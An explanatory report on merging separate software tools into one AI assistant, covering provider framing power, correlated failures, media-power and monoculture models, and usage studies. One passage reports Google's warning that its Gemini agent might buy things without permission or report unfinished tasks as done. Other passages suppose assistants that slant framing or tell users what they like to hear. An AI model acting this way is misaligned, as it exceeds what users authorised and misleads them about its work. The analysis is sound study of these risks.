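# Replacing many software tools with one AI assistant: who frames information, and what fails together

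## How separate tools are being folded into one assistant

A general assistant is an AI product that answers questions and does many kinds of task for which people used to open separate programs. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. The company that runs an assistant, its provider, chooses the underlying AI model, its standing instructions and the sources it can consult. Consolidation means replacing several independent tools or sources with one such assistant. It raises the questions of how much power the provider gains over what people read and believe, and whether mistakes that used to happen one at a time now happen together.

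On a working day in 2019, a hypothetical bookkeeper looks up a filing deadline on a search engine, reads the news on a newspaper's site, gets a route to a client from a map app, writes a letter in a word processor, adds up expenses in a spreadsheet, compares printers in an online shop, checks a rash against a hospital's health pages and fixes a small script in a code editor. She uses eight products from perhaps half a dozen companies. In late 2026 she can type all eight requests into one assistant, though assistants have taken over some of these tasks more fully than others. OpenAI's help page *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* lists search, documents, spreadsheets and software development within one program. Gemini can fill a shopping cart. Questions about the news, a route or a rash go into the same chat box as any other question.

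### The product changes of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released a separate desktop app for Codex, its coding agent (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app*). An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using other software. On July 9 OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*). The new app has three parts: Chat; Work, an agent that makes documents, spreadsheets, slides and small websites from a person's files and connected accounts; and Codex. It also has a built-in browser, and OpenAI began winding down Atlas, its standalone browser. OpenAI made all three parts available on every plan, including the free one. One reason for the merger is apparent in OpenAI's own figures, which show that more than 5 million people used Codex each week and more than 1 million used it for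 work outside software development. *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) called the result OpenAI's "long-awaited super app".

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Microsoft's customers disliked moving between the various Copilot tools and found the number of versions confusing. Microsoft had already put its consumer and business Copilots under one organization in March (*Announcing Copilot leadership update*, 2026). On August 18 it began moving personal users into a single updated app, according to its support page. On September 25 it publicly unveiled what Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, described as one interface for chatting, writing code and handing work to an agent called Autopilot.

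*Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) reports that by November 17 the new starting screen and the built-in Office functions were generally available, the coding part was due within weeks, and Autopilot was reaching early-access customers. Spataro, writing for Microsoft, recalls that asking, delegating and building used to happen in different tools and that "you were the glue holding it all together". This describes the nuisance fairly, but it leaves out that the person moving figures between programs also saw each one and could notice when it looked wrong.

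A merged product can also lack features that the separate tools had. In the August change, Microsoft retired group chats and podcasts. It also retired Deep Research, which produced long reports, for consumers.

Google has taken a different approach, keeping the existing apps but letting users reach them through its assistant. In May 2026, it announced in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) that Gemini would operate other companies' phone apps for the user, who may never look at their screens. For example, Gemini would turn a grocery list in a notes app into a delivery order, or find a tour on Expedia from a photograph of a brochure. It would also summarize and compare web pages in the Chrome browser, fill in forms, and turn rambling speech into a tidy message. Google presents this to app makers as extra traffic that requires no major engineering work.

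The feature's reach was still small in mid-2026. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* described it as a beta for rides, food and groceries on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and Korea. Users had to complete the last step themselves, such as placing the order. Google also warned that Gemini might add the wrong quantity, buy something without permission or report an unfinished task as done.

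### The layers of an assistant

Suppose the bookkeeper asks which printer to buy. Her program sends the question to a language model, along with text from the provider that she normally does not see and perhaps notes from her earlier chats. If the model needs current prices, the system retrieves pages from a search index. The model then writes an answer from this material, and the program displays it. Each part of this chain is a layer, and consolidation can happen at any layer.

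| Layer | What it does | What happens when products share it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Takes the request and displays the answer | One outage or one confusing screen stops every task |
| Underlying model | Interprets the request and writes the answer | A false belief learned in training turns up in each product |
| Search index | Supplies current pages | A page missing from the index is missing everywhere |
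| Stored memory | Supplies facts about the user and earlier work | One wrong note about the user affects later tasks |
| Provider's instructions | Set tone, limits and preferred sources | One edit changes answers on many subjects at once |

Brand names are a poor guide to which layers two products share. Copilot and ChatGPT compete for the same office workers, but Copilot long relied on OpenAI's models, as Fortune noted. In late 2025 Microsoft was still advertising GPT-5 in Copilot while adding models from Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude. Someone who checks a ChatGPT answer in Copilot may therefore be asking the same family of models twice. The answers can still differ because the two products use different instructions, memory and retrieved documents. But if an error comes from what the model learned, the second answer is a much weaker check than it seems.

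One brand can also contain several separate systems. Copilot users can now choose OpenAI or Anthropic models themselves, within their employer's rules, or let the software choose automatically. Microsoft's *Home* (2026) describes an early-access version for long tasks that splits a job among several agents, each with a model chosen for its part, and combines the results. Memory can be divided as well. Codex keeps its history separate from ChatGPT's inside the shared OpenAI app, and Microsoft keeps work and personal data apart.

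Even with a choice of models, Copilot relies on one component, Work IQ, to search a company's emails, meetings and files for whatever is relevant to the task. Spataro praises it because it "identifies what you can ignore". If Work IQ misses an important email, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model will both answer without that email.

### Two kinds of concentration

People who worry about assistants often conflate two kinds of concentration that can occur separately. Concentration across people means that many people depend on one source, as in a town where everyone reads the same newspaper but gets maps, medical advice and software from a dozen other places. Concentration across tasks means that one person depends on one system for everything. Someone who uses an assistant with only a thousand customers may depend on it to an extreme degree, even though the assistant has no effect on public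 opinion.

The two kinds of concentration cause different harms. If millions of people get the same slanted account of a pension reform, their errors do not cancel out when they vote. If a bookkeeper uses one system to look up a tax rule, write a spreadsheet formula and draft a letter to her client, a misreading of the rule can carry through all three, and she loses the chance that a separate tool might have exposed it. A widely used general assistant creates both kinds of concentration, so combining tools into one assistant matters more than adding another popular search engine would.

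Three terms recur in arguments about this, and each has a plain meaning.

*Epistemic influence* is the power to affect what people believe, notice or treat as settled. If a user asks about phone bills and an assistant lists three cheaper carriers, but does not mention that customers can ask their current carrier for a discount, it has influenced the user without saying anything false.

*Framing* is the selection, order and wording of information. It can change people's opinions even when every statement is true. For example, "ninety of a hundred patients survive this operation" and "ten of a hundred patients die" mean the same thing, but a frightened patient may well decide differently depending on which they read.

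*Correlated failure* means that failures occur together more often than they would if independent. Suppose the bookkeeper checks a deadline with two tools, each wrong one time in twenty. If their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in four hundred. If both rely on one model that gets the rule wrong, both can be wrong as often as one time in twenty, and their matching answers will falsely reassure her.

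### The worry in five premises

Put carefully, the case against consolidation needs five things to be true. All five are matters of fact.

1. **People replace other tools and do not merely add one.** If the bookkeeper still reads her newspaper and opens her map app, the assistant is a ninth source and her information may be more varied than before.
2. **The assistant selects and words what people see.** If it only passed on what the old tools would have displayed, the provider would have gained little.
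3. **The selection and wording move beliefs.** People might discount what an assistant tells them, or hold their views too firmly for phrasing to matter.
4. **The assistant's errors are shared across tasks and across people.** A system could be wrong in scattered, unrelated ways, in which case one product would behave much like many.
5. **Switching to a rival does not restore independence.** If it does, ordinary competition is most of the remedy.

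The concern about influence assumes that assistants replace separate tools, select what users see, and persuade them. The concern about joint failure assumes that assistants replace separate tools and that errors are shared, so it would hold even if no assistant ever changed anyone's mind. Whether rival assistants are independent matters to both concerns, because it determines how much a dissatisfied user can do alone.

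The product record most directly shows assistants selecting information for people. Gemini in Chrome summarizes pages that a person would otherwise have read. The Android dictation feature keeps what it identifies as the important parts of someone's speech and rewrites them, so the assistant also words what people tell each other. The user's final confirmation protects against unwanted purchases, but it is a weaker safeguard against slanted selection because the user hasn't seen the options Gemini passed over. Company announcements are no evidence of whether people drop their other tools, since a merged app shows only that the provider wants them to.

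Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe a move from search engines to "oracles", which they call "epistemic centralization". They argue that search engines pushed people to compare sources by displaying a ranked list with competing views and visible origins. A conversational assistant gathers and filters the material and returns one synthesis, so searching, judging and summarizing become a single step. Users still feel they understand, because an explanation is always there, but they can't check how the system chose and weighed the evidence. Citing research on automation, they also expect problems because people tend to accept confident recommendations and check less, especially when short of time.

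This states the selection premise well but is rather generous to search. A search engine also ranks the world's pages by one company's rules, and users can stop at the first result. The paper is also theoretical. Gutoreva and colleagues say that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims made with chatbots in mind may not carry over to agents that work for long periods. They use "centralization" to mean merging the stages of finding something out. That could happen inside a product that only does search, so it does not by itself show that having one system for every task is dangerous.

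Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) give more attention to shared error in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. They argue that if most people come to rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives, the agents' behavior may converge and produce monocultures, in which a whole society relies on the same system or on systems with common parts. Ways of framing a problem or weighing evidence could then become uniform. Agents that depend on proprietary data could also give their owners outsized influence over public discussion. Cross-checking could mislead people too, because several agents might publish material that comes from one origin but looks like agreement among independent sources.

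The same paper also warns of the opposite problem, that a highly personalized assistant may shut each user into a separate silo by showing only what suits that person. One provider could cause both uniformity and silos if its shared model makes the same mistakes for everyone while its assistant uses memory to tell each person what they like to hear. Marchal and colleagues present all of this as a forecast. They work at Google, which sells one of the assistants in question, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though their warnings about outsized influence hardly serve it.

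### The case for one good assistant

Marchal and colleagues also describe what a good assistant could add. It could flag a false claim in a political speech as the listener hears it. In a meeting with a lawyer, doctor or broker, who usually knows far more than the client, it could explain jargon, look for conflicts of interest and suggest questions. It could show people material they would never have searched for, argue the minority view to a group that agrees too easily, and help record oral traditions that archives have neglected. A person with such an assistant might have a wider range of information than someone with eight narrow tools and no time to compare them.

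The tools on the bookkeeper's list may also have come from fewer companies than the list suggests. In 2019, Google alone could have supplied her search engine, map and spreadsheet. Using separate tools also leads to errors when someone copies the wrong cell or forgets what the first program displayed.

Suppose a bookkeeper uses eight tools, each for a different task, and each fails independently on one day in twenty. At least one fails on about a third of days, but all eight almost never fail on the same day. If she replaces them with one assistant that fails on only one day in fifty, but fails at everything when it does, her average number of failed tasks drops from 0.4 a day to 0.16, and she has far fewer days with any failure. On those days, though, every answer is wrong, and she has no second tool open that might reveal it. Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, since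 a model that misreads a tax rule can still give good directions. The switch may well be worthwhile for one bookkeeper. It looks worse if a hundred million people switch to the same provider, because the assistant may fail for all of them on the same day.

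## Formal models of influence and shared failure

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have modeled influence and shared failure separately. Most models concern television networks, hiring software or teams of scientists. They can also be applied to AI assistants, but one has to check which assumption produces each model's result and whether it holds for an assistant.

### Reach, market share and attention share

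*Media Power* (Prat, 2015) examines how far the owner of a news organization could push an election by slanting its coverage. The economist Andrea Prat defines a media organization's power as its ability to get voters to elect someone they would reject if reporting were unbiased. He starts with where each voter gets political news and then combines this information across voters, whereas regulators usually look at one platform at a time, such as newspapers or television.

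This requires a measure that regulators rarely use, called *attention share*. A source's attention share is an average over everyone, in which a person who uses the source counts as one divided by the number of sources that person uses, and a person who doesn't use it counts as zero. It differs from the source's *reach*, which is the share of people who use it at all, and from its *market share*, which is its share of the audience on its own platform.

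*Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) illustrates the difference with an imaginary country of three equal groups. One group watches only TV1, another watches TV2 and reads Newspaper 1, and the third reads Newspaper 2 and two websites.

| Source | Reach | Market share | Attention share | Power bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| TV2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
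| Newspaper 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Newspaper 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Website 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Website 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/8 |

The six sources have the same reach and the same market share. But TV1's viewers use no other source, so if TV1 lies to them, they hear nothing that contradicts it.

### From attention share to a bound on power

The last column of the table follows from the attention share in a few lines. Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if all reporting were unbiased. Sources with a combined attention share *a* now put everything behind candidate A, and in the worst case a fraction *a* of the electorate votes as they wish. B keeps only (1 − *a*)*s*. The largest *s* that the slanted sources can still cancel out solves (1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2, which gives *s* = 1/(2(1 − *a*)). B would have won by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, and putting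 in the value of *s* gives

power = *a*/(1 − *a*).

When *a* reaches one half, the formula gives 1, which means a lead of 100 percentage points. No lead can be larger, so Prat caps the index at 1. In this model, a source with half of everyone's attention could get any candidate elected.

Suppose everyone in a country uses five sources equally and one of them is a general assistant. Its attention share is 0.20 and its power bound is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, so at worst its provider could turn a 62.5 to 37.5 percent result into a tie. Then a quarter of the people drop the other four sources. The assistant's share rises to one for them, and its average share across the population becomes 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.40. The bound rises to 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, which is enough to turn an 83 to 17 percent result into a tie. The assistant has the same number of users as before, so a regulator who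 counted users would not detect the change.

The jump depends on an assumption about memory. The simple formula assumes that each voter recalls one news item, drawn at random from everything they saw, so someone with five sources has a one in five chance of remembering the slanted one. Prat shows that if voters instead take in and weigh an unlimited number of items, the bound depends on the median voter's attention share. In the example, the median voter still uses five sources, so the bound stays at 0.25 however heavily the other quarter relies on one source. Because nobody knows how much voters remember, Prat also computes the worst case across possible combinations of memory in different groups. In this example, the worst case gives the same 0.25 and 0.67 as the simple formula, but in American survey data it gives values roughly twice as high.

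All of these numbers are upper limits. They assume an owner who cares only about electing one candidate, voters who suspect nothing and never switch sources, and rival sources that carry on as before. The journal version, *Media Power* (Prat, 2018), calls the result a "robust upper bound", and an explanation published by the World Economic Forum describes it as a guide to "the highest damage potential of any media ownership pattern". If voters instead fully understand the owner's motives, an owner who does not control every source may have no power.

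Kennedy and Prat cover the intermediate cases by letting only a fraction *v* of voters be naive, which changes the formula to *va*/(1 − *va*). If a quarter of voters are naive, the assistant's bound in the example still roughly doubles, but from a much smaller number, rising from about 5 points to 11.

A media company's likely influence can be far below its theoretical maximum. For 2012, Prat puts the simple index for News Corp, the owner of Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, at 22 percentage points, enough to swing almost every American presidential election. When Prat recalibrates the model with an estimate of how much Fox News changed votes, the model implies that 91 percent of voters are immune and that News Corp has a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election. Using a survey of more than 72,000 people across 36 countries, Kennedy and Prat find that the most powerful news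 organization holds an attention share of about 12 percent on average, which corresponds to a bound of 15 points.

Assistants are hard to fit into this scheme. Kennedy and Prat treat news aggregators as sources in their own right, because a site that writes nothing can still favor some stories by adjusting its algorithm. An assistant is even more clearly a source, since it also chooses the words. But if someone follows four newspapers by asking an assistant to summarize them, a survey will record five sources and give the assistant a share of 0.20, even though one company selected and phrased nearly everything that person read. Counting time instead of sources can also understate an assistant's influence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, which explains the same approach in plain language, weights sources by hours of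 use. An assistant that settles a question in ten seconds would count for very little next to an hour of television.

### When rival persuaders reveal more

Concentration can matter even if the provider has no political aims, because somebody else may have them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a politician who faces re-election and wants to suppress a damaging story. An outlet that stays silent gives up the money and prestige of a scoop, so the politician has to compensate every outlet, and the total price rises with the number of independent outlets. If most people get their news through one assistant, a deal with its provider may be enough. The essay also reports that heads of government stay in office about five years on average where the top five newspapers have less than 75 percent of the audience, and more than ten years where those newspapers have a larger share.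 This fits the model, but the causation could also run the other way, since a leader who stays in office for a decade has time to bring the press under friendly owners.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that having more providers does not always make users better informed. They study several senders who each choose what information to produce for a receiver, and they compare the result with what the senders would reveal if they colluded. Competition can leave the receiver knowing more or less than collusion would.

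Their condition for a guaranteed improvement is that any one sender, acting alone, can move the receiver to any feasible outcome that is more informative, whatever the other senders are doing. If that holds, competition never reveals less than collusion, whatever the senders want. This is because no sender can take back what a rival has disclosed, and any sender who would gain from having a further fact known will disclose it.

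In the earlier example, an assistant lists three cheaper phone carriers but leaves out the discount available from the current one. A second assistant, whose provider would profit from mentioning the discount, corrects the omission if it can find the page. If both assistants rely on a search index that lacks the page, the condition fails, because the second assistant can't disclose the discount despite its provider's incentive to do so. The model also assumes that the receiver sees what all the senders disclose. A user who asks only one assistant sees only what that assistant discloses, even if ten providers are competing for customers.

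### One cause behind eight tasks

When the bookkeeper replaced eight tools with one assistant, she got a more reliable product and a shared point of failure at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. To isolate the effect of the shared point of failure, we can hold reliability constant. She has eight tasks a day, and each has a 2 percent chance of failing with either setup.

If eight independent tools each fail on 2 percent of days, the chance that all eight work on a given day is 0.98^8, or 85.1 percent, so at least one fails on 14.9 percent of days. The chance that all eight fail on the same day is 0.02^8, about one in 39 trillion. If one assistant does all eight jobs and its failures all have a single cause, all eight jobs fail together on 2 percent of days. The expected number of failed jobs is 0.16 a day in both cases.

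Over 250 working days, she can expect 40 failed tasks under either arrangement. With separate tools, the failures are spread over about 37 days, usually one per day, while with the assistant they all occur on five days when nothing works.

Whether one assistant or eight separate tools is better depends on the harm a failure does. If each failed task wastes an hour, there is no difference. If any interruption spoils the day, or if all eight tasks are steps in one tax return that is worthless unless every step is right, the assistant is better, because the chance that all eight tasks succeed is 98 percent with the assistant and 85.1 percent with separate tools. The separate tools are better if she can work around one broken tool but not eight, or if she relies on some tools to catch the mistakes of others.

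These results depend on the assumption that the assistant's failures have one cause. Suppose instead that only half the risk is shared. Each day there is a 1 percent chance that a common fault breaks all eight tasks, and each task has enough separate risk to bring its total chance of failure to 2 percent. At least one task then fails on about 8.7 percent of days, roughly midway between the fully shared and fully independent cases. But all eight fail together on about 1 percent of days, which would practically never happen with independent tools. The risk of a total breakdown is almost exactly the risk of the common fault, so even a small shared risk is enough to create it.

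Sharing does more harm when the assistant checks its own work. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong. An independent checker that catches nine errors in ten leaves 20 of them. Now suppose the assistant does the checking with the same skill, but 80 percent of its errors come from false information that it also uses when it checks, such as a wrong tax rule. It passes all 160 of those errors and catches 36 of the other 40, so 164 wrong answers remain, about eight times as many, and all are marked as checked. The 80 percent is only an illustration. A self-check can be very useful if it includes an outside test, such as running a spreadsheet formula on figures with a known result, because the arithmetic does not depend on the model's version of the tax rule.

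### How many sources several sources are worth

People who distrust one assistant may ask a few others and go with the consensus. How much this helps depends on how correlated the assistants' errors are.

Suppose *N* sources estimate the same number, say next year's inflation. Their errors average out to zero over many questions, each has the same variance *V*, and any two have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the average of all *N* estimates adds up *N* variances of *V* and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rV*, divided by *N* squared. This comes to *V*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. If the sources were fully independent, the average of *M* of them would have variance *V*/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

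*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

| Sources consulted | Effective number if *r* = 0.2 | Effective number if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.25 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so two loosely related sources are more informative than any number of closely related ones. Someone who has asked two assistants with a correlation of 0.8 gains almost nothing by asking eight more. Researchers have measured how often real models err together, so *r* can be estimated from data.

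The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, all sources are equally accurate, and no source has a constant slant. The last assumption is the most likely to fail. If every assistant describes pension reform in slightly alarming terms, averaging their descriptions does not reduce the alarm, and the effective number does not measure it.

Attention shares have a weakness when assistants share a language model. Kennedy and Prat merge news outlets that have a common owner, so that they count as one source. In 2019 they had no reason to merge outlets that share a language model, so their method would count two assistants from different companies as two sources even if both ran on the same model.

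### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

In the models discussed so far, sharing a tool does harm only when something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing can also lower the quality of decisions when nothing fails, even if the shared tool is more accurate than any it replaces.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluators, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms move in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

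1. Suppose the algorithm and the evaluators are equally accurate and the rival uses the algorithm. A firm that hires second from the same list has to take the list's second choice. With its own list it takes its own first choice, unless the rival has already hired that person. So long as first choices are better on average than second choices when two lists disagree, the firm does better with its own list.
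2. Now improve the algorithm little by little. If it were almost perfect, the firm would certainly prefer it. Somewhere in between lies a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm earns the same either way.
3. At that level, let the firm use its own evaluators and ask what happens if the rival does so too. The rival now chooses less well and leaves better people behind, so the firm gains. Both firms would therefore earn more if neither used the algorithm than they do when both use it.
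4. Improve the algorithm by a hair more. Each firm now strictly prefers it, whatever the other does. Because earnings change smoothly with accuracy, both still earn less than they would if both used evaluators.

Both firms end up worse off even though each acts sensibly. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which opening a new road slows down every driver.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 when all use the algorithm and about 0.552 when all use evaluators. In another, with two firms and three candidates, the total falls by about 4 percent. They can also construct far worse cases, including some in which a positive total turns negative. Sharing a ranking makes no difference under one standard model, which fills each place by a fresh random draw among the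 remaining candidates. With fifteen candidates and a certain kind of random error, a firm does better by sharing its rival's list even when its own evaluators are equally accurate.

The result assumes rivalry, so it applies to general assistants only where users compete for something scarce, as when a thousand tourists ask which small guesthouse to book. Firms compete in this way when they want to hire the same person, but two bookkeepers can both use the right filing deadline, and neither loses because the other asked the same assistant. The result also requires that the shared tool be only somewhat better than the alternatives. If it is much better, everyone gains from it, whether or not they compete.

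Later papers suggest that the damage is limited even among rival firms. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) notes that if every firm simply interviews the top scorers, they all pursue the same applicants, and each applicant gets the same decision everywhere. Total welfare can improve greatly when firms consider each other's behavior in deciding how to use the scores. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight limit on how much welfare selfish behavior can destroy in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. The question remains open for other models of monoculture.

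*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further and argues that the comparison is unfair to shared systems. Firms that use their own evaluators collectively have many independent estimates of each candidate, while firms that share one algorithm have only one. If the shared system averages all the firms' separate estimates, monoculture does better than independent judgment in simulations of both one-at-a-time and simultaneous hiring. The effective-number formula applies here too, since the benefit of pooling ten independent judgments depends on people still making them. An assistant that combined independent sources would have the same advantage, but would lose it if people stopped maintaining those sources because everyone asked the assistant instead.

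### Who gets left out

Averages can hide a person whom every system fails. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this systemic failure. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were independent, which is the product of the systems' individual failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that the systems all fail the same person no more often than chance would produce, and a ratio above 1 means that they do so more often.

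If the bookkeeper checks a deadline with two tools that are each wrong one time in twenty and rely on the same mistaken model, the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.0025, or 20. The ratio also works for the eight tasks, because the systems need not do the same job. With one fully shared cause, it is 0.02 divided by 0.02 to the eighth power, or about 780 billion. The figure is that large mostly because eight independent failures are so improbable, so comparisons make sense only between cases with similar failure rates and the same number of systems.

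Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. They trained models for different prediction tasks, such as whether someone has a job or health insurance, on American census data and on German credit records. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models each trained on different people's records, and sharing the data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. The method of adaptation mattered a great deal, and failures overlapped more when the researchers froze the foundation model and trained only a simple layer on top than when they retrained the model itself for each task. Knowing that many products share a model is therefore not enough to tell how much their errors overlap, though a general assistant that answers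 all eight requests with one unmodified model may be closer to the frozen case. The experiments counted wrong predictions on benchmark datasets, not harm to real applicants.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reach a conclusion about applicants contrary to the usual worry. They model a market with many firms and applicants, in which each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above its bar and applicants accept the offer they like best. All firms see the same imperfect score under monoculture, while each firm's score has its own independent error under polyculture.

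Firms do better under polyculture, where an applicant gets a job if the best of their many scores is above the cutoff. With enough firms, that best score separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly. Applicants, however, do better on average under monoculture, because anyone who passes the cutoff at one firm passes it at all of them and can take their favorite job. Under polyculture, applicants get offers from only some firms, and many have to settle for one they ranked low.

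The number of jobs in this model is fixed, so monoculture cannot leave more applicants without one. If there are 500 openings and 1,000 applicants, 500 people go without under either system, and monoculture only changes which 500. It more often excludes people whom a fully informed employer would have hired. A strong applicant may have a better chance of getting their favorite job under monoculture but a worse chance of getting any job, so which system is better for them depends on how much risk they can bear. The systemic failure ratio would rise under monoculture in this market even though the number of people without a job stays the same, which is a reason to read the ratio alongside that number.

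Most of what assistants do does not involve allocating a fixed number of places. Any share of the people who ask about a rash could get a bad answer, and if one model misreads rashes on dark skin, nobody else gets a better answer to make up for it. Peng and Garg's reassurance does not carry over to such cases, and they note that their results do not address biases that monoculture could spread across a whole market. Their finding for firms also depends on extreme errors being rare. If large overestimates are common, an applicant's best score may be mostly luck and reveal much less about the applicant.

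### One adviser for a scientific community

In hiring models, the set of candidates is fixed. In research and much other work, people also have to discover the options, and a shared adviser can affect how long they keep looking. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities of 100 researchers working on one hard problem. A research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several others. The AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyze data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial.

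In every round, a researcher may copy a more successful colleague. Otherwise, the researcher either consults the AI or independently changes one decision to see whether it helps. The AI gives everyone the same advice, which is to copy the ten computational decisions of whoever is doing best. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared it with an otherwise identical community that had no AI.

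Uniform advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25 percent on average during the search. Its effect on the final result depended on how much the AI's ten decisions interacted with the other ten. When they hardly interacted, low or moderate use of the AI improved the result, because the leader's choices also worked for the rest. When they interacted strongly, the leader's choices often suited nobody else. The AI then brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use made the community worse off, partly because its members spent rounds on useless suggestions instead of exploring.

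The AI helped both narrowly and broadly skilled communities early on. Researchers who could each explore only five of the decisions on their own kept a small benefit to the end. Those who could explore fifteen often finished worse off than they would have without the AI, because they settled on a decent strategy before anyone found a better one. An evaluator who saw only the early rounds would have recommended the AI to both communities.

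Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, copying a researcher chosen at random from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader, helped only when the problem was separable. The second was personalized advice, which told each researcher which single computational decision to change, given all their other decisions. This helped across many more conditions, and at low rates of use it kept diversity at or slightly above the level without AI. It worked even better when researchers spent their own time on the decisions the AI could not handle.

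The harm from uniform advice depends on the assumption that the adviser copies the current leader and ignores each researcher's circumstances. The benefit of personalization depends on an equally strong assumption, that the adviser knows which change would help each person most. The results held qualitatively when the adviser sometimes made mistakes, but its advice was still meant to improve the researcher's work. A commercial assistant that personalized its advice to please users could keep a community diverse without improving anyone's research.

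## Whether people settle on one tool: usage records and search-market studies

Every model of a shared adviser needs an assumption about how much people rely on it. Fazelpour and colleagues, for example, chose how often their simulated researchers consulted the AI. Browsing records and surveys partly show how much people rely on real assistants. They also test the premise that people replace other tools with an assistant rather than use it alongside them.

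People could settle on one tool in two ways. An assistant could replace search engines, news sites and office programs, or one assistant could replace its rivals. For example, a bookkeeper might give up Google for AI assistants but still switch between ChatGPT and Claude every day.

### Search habits after people take up an assistant

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found the clearest sign of replacement. They used records of the web pages that American households visited on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. In 1,008 households, someone began using ChatGPT regularly, meaning in at least three consecutive weeks. Compared with households that took it up later, these households searched Google, Bing and Yahoo more for the first four weeks. Their searching then declined, and 20 to 30 weeks after adoption it had dropped by about 39 percent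 of its earlier average.

But households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Somebody looking for a job may start using it and search the web heavily in the same month, then search less once hired. So Shi and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the drop.

Shi and colleagues came closer to a causal answer by studying a change OpenAI made on February 5, 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. They compared households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with households that had been using Gemini. The ChatGPT households used the assistant more after that date, but their conventional searching showed no detectable change overall. Among those that had searched little before, it fell by 3.7 searches a week, or about 36 percent. Among heavier searchers, the estimated change was positive but imprecise.

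This may be because the two groups search for different things. Before the change, light searchers more often ended up on the sites of software tools and brands, and heavy searchers on social media and adult sites. An assistant can recommend a printer, but it can't replace a video or discussion that exists only on one site. If this is right, assistants replace search for particular tasks, and how much searching a person gives up depends on what they used it for.

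In more recent records, from February and March 2026, people seem to be adding assistants to their other tools more than replacing those tools. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied volunteers in the United States and Britain who let a company log their browsing and their use of assistants' websites, mostly those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The study split each person's activity into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes of inactivity. Averaged over people, 34 percent of the sessions with an assistant contained no other browsing, while 46 percent included a visit to a search engine.

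The order of events also differed. People opened pages after searching in 60 percent of sessions and before searching in 47 percent. With assistants, they opened pages beforehand in about 46 percent of sessions and afterwards in 39 percent. Iannelli and Ai found the same pattern in the second month and in every category of website they could distinguish, including shopping and news. Someone who reads three articles and then asks ChatGPT about them has added a source. But the logs contain times and site names, not the text of chats, so the pages people opened beforehand may have had nothing to do with what they asked.

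The shares depend heavily on the counting method. If all sessions count equally, the proportion with no other browsing falls from 47 percent to 29 percent as the inactivity cutoff rises from 15 minutes to an hour. The proportion was also far higher in the United States than in Britain. The logs miss phone apps, where people may be more likely to ask a quick question and stop. Iannelli and Ai work for the company Scrunch AI and withhold the number of volunteers as commercially sensitive.

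The two studies are compatible, because a person who cuts her searches from 25 a week to 15 may still run one of the 15 in the same half hour as a chat. Iannelli and Ai measured how people combine the tools, and they state that they can't determine from their data whether total searching fell.

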